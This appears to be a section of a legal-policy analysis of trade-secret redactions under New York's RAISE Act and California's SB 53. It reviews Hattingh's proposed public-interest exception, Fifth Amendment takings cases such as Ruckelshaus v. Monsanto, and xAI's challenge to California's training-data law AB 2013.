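Fear of penalties is a weak reason to publish a trade secret. In *New York's RAISE Act*, the lawyer Eden calls the $1 million maximum for a first violation "a rounding error, not a deterrent" for companies with revenue in the tens of billions. Eden meant this as a criticism of the law, but a company that can easily absorb the fine doesn't need to disclose a valuable method to avoid it. The fines for bad documents also apply only to large frontier developers, and smaller ones publish little worth redacting.

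An order to publish the redacted text would be a more serious threat to a company than a fine. The June 2025 bill expressly let the attorney general seek an injunction. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists injunctions among the final law's remedies too, but the law's penalty section provides only for fines. The attorney general might seek an order under New York's general law against repeated or persistent illegality by businesses. The company could then defend its redaction in court before publishing anything.

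The state's files should contain few technical secrets, because companies don't have to submit their unredacted frameworks and can summarize an internal-use assessment by giving its result without the method. The redaction clause doesn't cover these summaries, so companies have reason to word them carefully.

New York protects reports less firmly than California does when officials share them. SB 53 directs California's officials to "strongly consider" trade-secret risks before passing on a report, as Gluck notes, while New York leaves this to DIGIT's discretion. If states adopted the sharing platform that Narayan proposes, more officials would have access to the reports, and one of them might leak a report. A leak could embarrass a company or reveal what an unreleased model can do, but it would seldom explain how to build the model.

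### The complaint that companies can hide too much

In September 2025 Hattingh, a doctoral researcher at Yale Law School, examined four transparency bills, from New York, California, Michigan and Illinois. He was mainly worried that they protected too much. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law should protect them, but he objected that the bills always favoured secrecy when it conflicted with the public's need to understand a catastrophic risk.

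One danger he saw was that a company would redact a genuine secret that the public needs to know. Almost any valuable confidential information can be a trade secret, including a model's architecture, the computing power behind it and knowledge of which ideas failed. Testing procedures are likely to qualify, and they are also what a reader most needs to judge whether a company's safeguards work. Hattingh adds that a general description of a test may not be enough. Outsiders sometimes need databases or even model weights to assess a danger, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

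The other danger was that companies would claim trade secrets they don't have. Hattingh cites broad claims of secrecy over fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, workforce diversity data and the algorithms that courts use in sentencing. Often only a court can settle whether something is a trade secret. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to redact anything that might qualify, especially if it wants to hide the information for other reasons.

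Hattingh found the bills' safeguards weak. He wrote that all four required companies to describe and justify their redactions, but New York's June 2025 bill, as the State Senate printed it, contains no such duty. His criticism therefore applied to that bill more strongly than he realised. New York officials could ask for a fuller copy, but he pointed out that they had no duty to ask and no instructions on what to do with it. The Michigan and Illinois bills also required annual audits, but he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims.

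### The two proposed fixes

Hattingh first proposes a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to "reasonably inform the public" about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as public safety. The law could also list items that always stay secret, such as model weights.

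Some state laws already limit trade secret protection for safety information. California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and Pennsylvania can require owners of storage tanks to disclose safety information even if it is a trade secret. A proposed federal law on AI liability would offer developers legal protection in return for public disclosure, and would let them redact only secrets unrelated to safety.

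The second fix is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends its redactions and its reasons to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can respond and suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

A legislature could make review of redactions optional or mandatory, or give it to an independent body. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let officials challenge claims of secrecy, and the federal rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

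The procedure would expose false trade-secret claims while keeping genuine secrets protected. The exception, however, would require companies to publish some genuine secrets, so the strong form of the trade-secret objection would become true for those secrets.

Hattingh argues that the burden would be small. Unless the state objected, the exception would apply only if the developer itself decided that the information was indispensable, that it could not inform the public in another way and that no other ground for redaction applied. But a developer deciding alone will seldom find that the exception applies. Hattingh concedes that without some procedure for challenges, the exception might do little to change what companies redact.

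The company in the invented framework wants to withhold the steps of a cheap new test. Under the exception, the attorney general would have to decide whether the public could judge the company's safeguards without those steps. The public probably could, if the company explained what the test measures and an independent evaluator had confirmed in confidence that it works. If nobody outside the company had examined the test, the case for publishing the steps would be stronger. However, a company that expects to have to publish its best test methods has less reason to invest in them.

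Confidential review by the state would avoid much of that harm. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) allows that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in training data. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, and it makes the contest procedure easier to defend than the exception.

### Why a later law might have to pay for secrets

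Hattingh still considers the exception the more important fix because of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, some of it under a federal law that promised confidentiality. A later law allowed the agency to disclose that data. The Court held that disclosing it could be a taking, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that it would stay secret. Data that Monsanto submitted after the law changed had no such protection, since the company knew the new terms. The Court left the law standing and told Monsanto to seek compensation. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

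In 2002 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit went further, ruling for Philip Morris even though nobody had explicitly promised the company secrecy. The company had challenged a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if this could reduce risks to public health. According to Hattingh, the court inferred an expectation of secrecy from a long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

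He fears that AI companies will come to expect the same. If the first transparency laws let them redact every trade secret, they could later argue that they had invested billions on that understanding. A state that then wanted stricter disclosure might lose in court or have to pay. With an exception in the first laws, companies would know from the start that they may have to disclose some secrets.

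Even without the exception, the final New York law gives companies some warning that DIGIT may consider requiring further publication, so a company can't easily claim that New York promised to leave the rules alone. The state can also cite *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court found that the company had no protected expectation of confidentiality for data it submitted before the promise of confidentiality, when the law didn't settle whether the agency could disclose it. The Court reasoned that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen disclosure. The First Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in New York.

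The New York law, however, protects trade secrets without exception. A company's claim to rely on that protection will get stronger the longer the clause stays in force. If New York changed the law, it could probably impose stricter terms on methods that companies develop afterward, but it would have a weaker case for applying them to older methods.

### Which criticisms the final law met

The final law addressed one of these criticisms by requiring companies to explain their redactions, but it narrowed access to the full text.

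| Criticism | Final law |
|---|---|
| The June 2025 bill did not require companies to explain redactions | Met: companies must describe and justify them, as far as the reason for secrecy permits |
| No standard for a sufficient explanation | Not met, though DIGIT could write one |
| No public-interest exception | Not met |
| No procedure for contesting a redaction | Not met: the attorney general would have to sue |
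| Officials may request the fuller text but don't have to | Worse: the law gives them no express right to request it |
| Companies may come to expect permanent secrecy | Partly met by DIGIT's power to require more publication |

The lack of a procedure is a bigger problem because there is also no right of access. The attorney general must judge whether a redaction looks suspicious from the published page and the company's own note, which may be too vague to help much. The company must keep the evidence, but someone first has to find a reason to investigate.

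DIGIT could fix some of this through rulemaking. It could probably ask for the unredacted text and set a standard for the notes. Adding a public-interest exception for the framework itself would be harder, because an agency's rule can't take away a right that the statute gives.

### What companies already publish

Most frontier developers published documents of this kind before any state required them, with what Hattingh calls "notable exceptions". Some use other names for them, such as "Responsible Scaling Policy". The Legislature found that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information.

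This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, because companies with valuable secrets decided they could describe how they manage catastrophic risks without revealing those secrets. It is weaker evidence about accidental leaks, since a company that publishes voluntarily can skip an awkward topic, while the final law requires details on all ten topics.

California's SB 53 is a closer comparison because its duties are nearly identical and already apply. According to Gluck's summary, its redaction clause also protects trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and developers must likewise describe their redactions publicly and keep the unredacted material for five years. The main difference in the framework duty is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each one. Gluck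 thinks this may have no practical effect, or may modestly signal that New York expects companies to say more about what they actually do.

Because SB 53 requires companies to describe their redactions, anyone can look for those descriptions in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Frequent redactions for trade secrets would suggest that the law's required disclosures do cover valuable information, but would also strengthen the complaint that companies withhold too much. A framework without redactions would be harder to interpret, because its developer may have had nothing to hide or may have written too vaguely to reveal any secrets. Hattingh notes that developers have considerable freedom in what they include and how they frame it.

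### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

One developer, Elon Musk's xAI, has sued over trade secrets, but its suit challenges California's AB 2013 rather than SB 53. xAI filed it on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 and companies' duties under SB 53 took effect. The company calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

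AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources of the data, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data and whether it bought or licensed any of it. It applies to systems released since 2022. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it has no exception for trade secrets.

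xAI argues that the law takes its property, compels it to speak and is too vague. It makes the property argument in two ways, which Hattingh explains. The more aggressive claim is that California is seizing the secrets outright. He knows of no company that has ever won such a claim over trade secrets, and he argues that xAI would have to show more than that a summary gives clues to a secret or partly reveals it. The more conventional claim is that the law interferes too much with xAI's property. A court would weigh the economic damage, the public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

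The company published a short summary the day after it sued. It said the summary revealed no secrets but argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. Anthropic and OpenAI also published summaries, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to be a trade secret. For example, a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing an unusual filtering method.

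On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals. The company had argued that differences between companies' datasets affect competition, but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The judge also found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but that this was not enough to suspend the law.

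xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It now argues that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. This is the weak form of the trade-secret objection, applied to training data. California replies that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its own proceedings, and developers must still comply with AB 2013.

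A decision on the property claim would apply only partly to New York. If xAI won, New York could answer that its law lets companies redact their secrets and serves a stronger public interest, since it concerns mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Hattingh expects the RAISE Act and SB 53 to be safer from such challenges for both reasons. New York's law also gives companies notice before their duties begin, while AB 2013 covers systems released before it existed. A win for xAI would do more harm to a future public-interest exception than to the current law, because the exception would remove the redaction protection that AB 2013 lacks.

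If xAI lost its appeal because it failed to identify a secret, the ruling would support New York's attorney general in demanding specifics from a company that defends a redaction. But it would not settle what a company may redact in New York. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, on its free-speech claim could threaten the RAISE Act as well as SB 53, while a ruling on trade secrets would probably endanger other transparency laws less. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win. If California lost on free speech, New York's redaction clause would be little help against an objection to having to publish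 at all.
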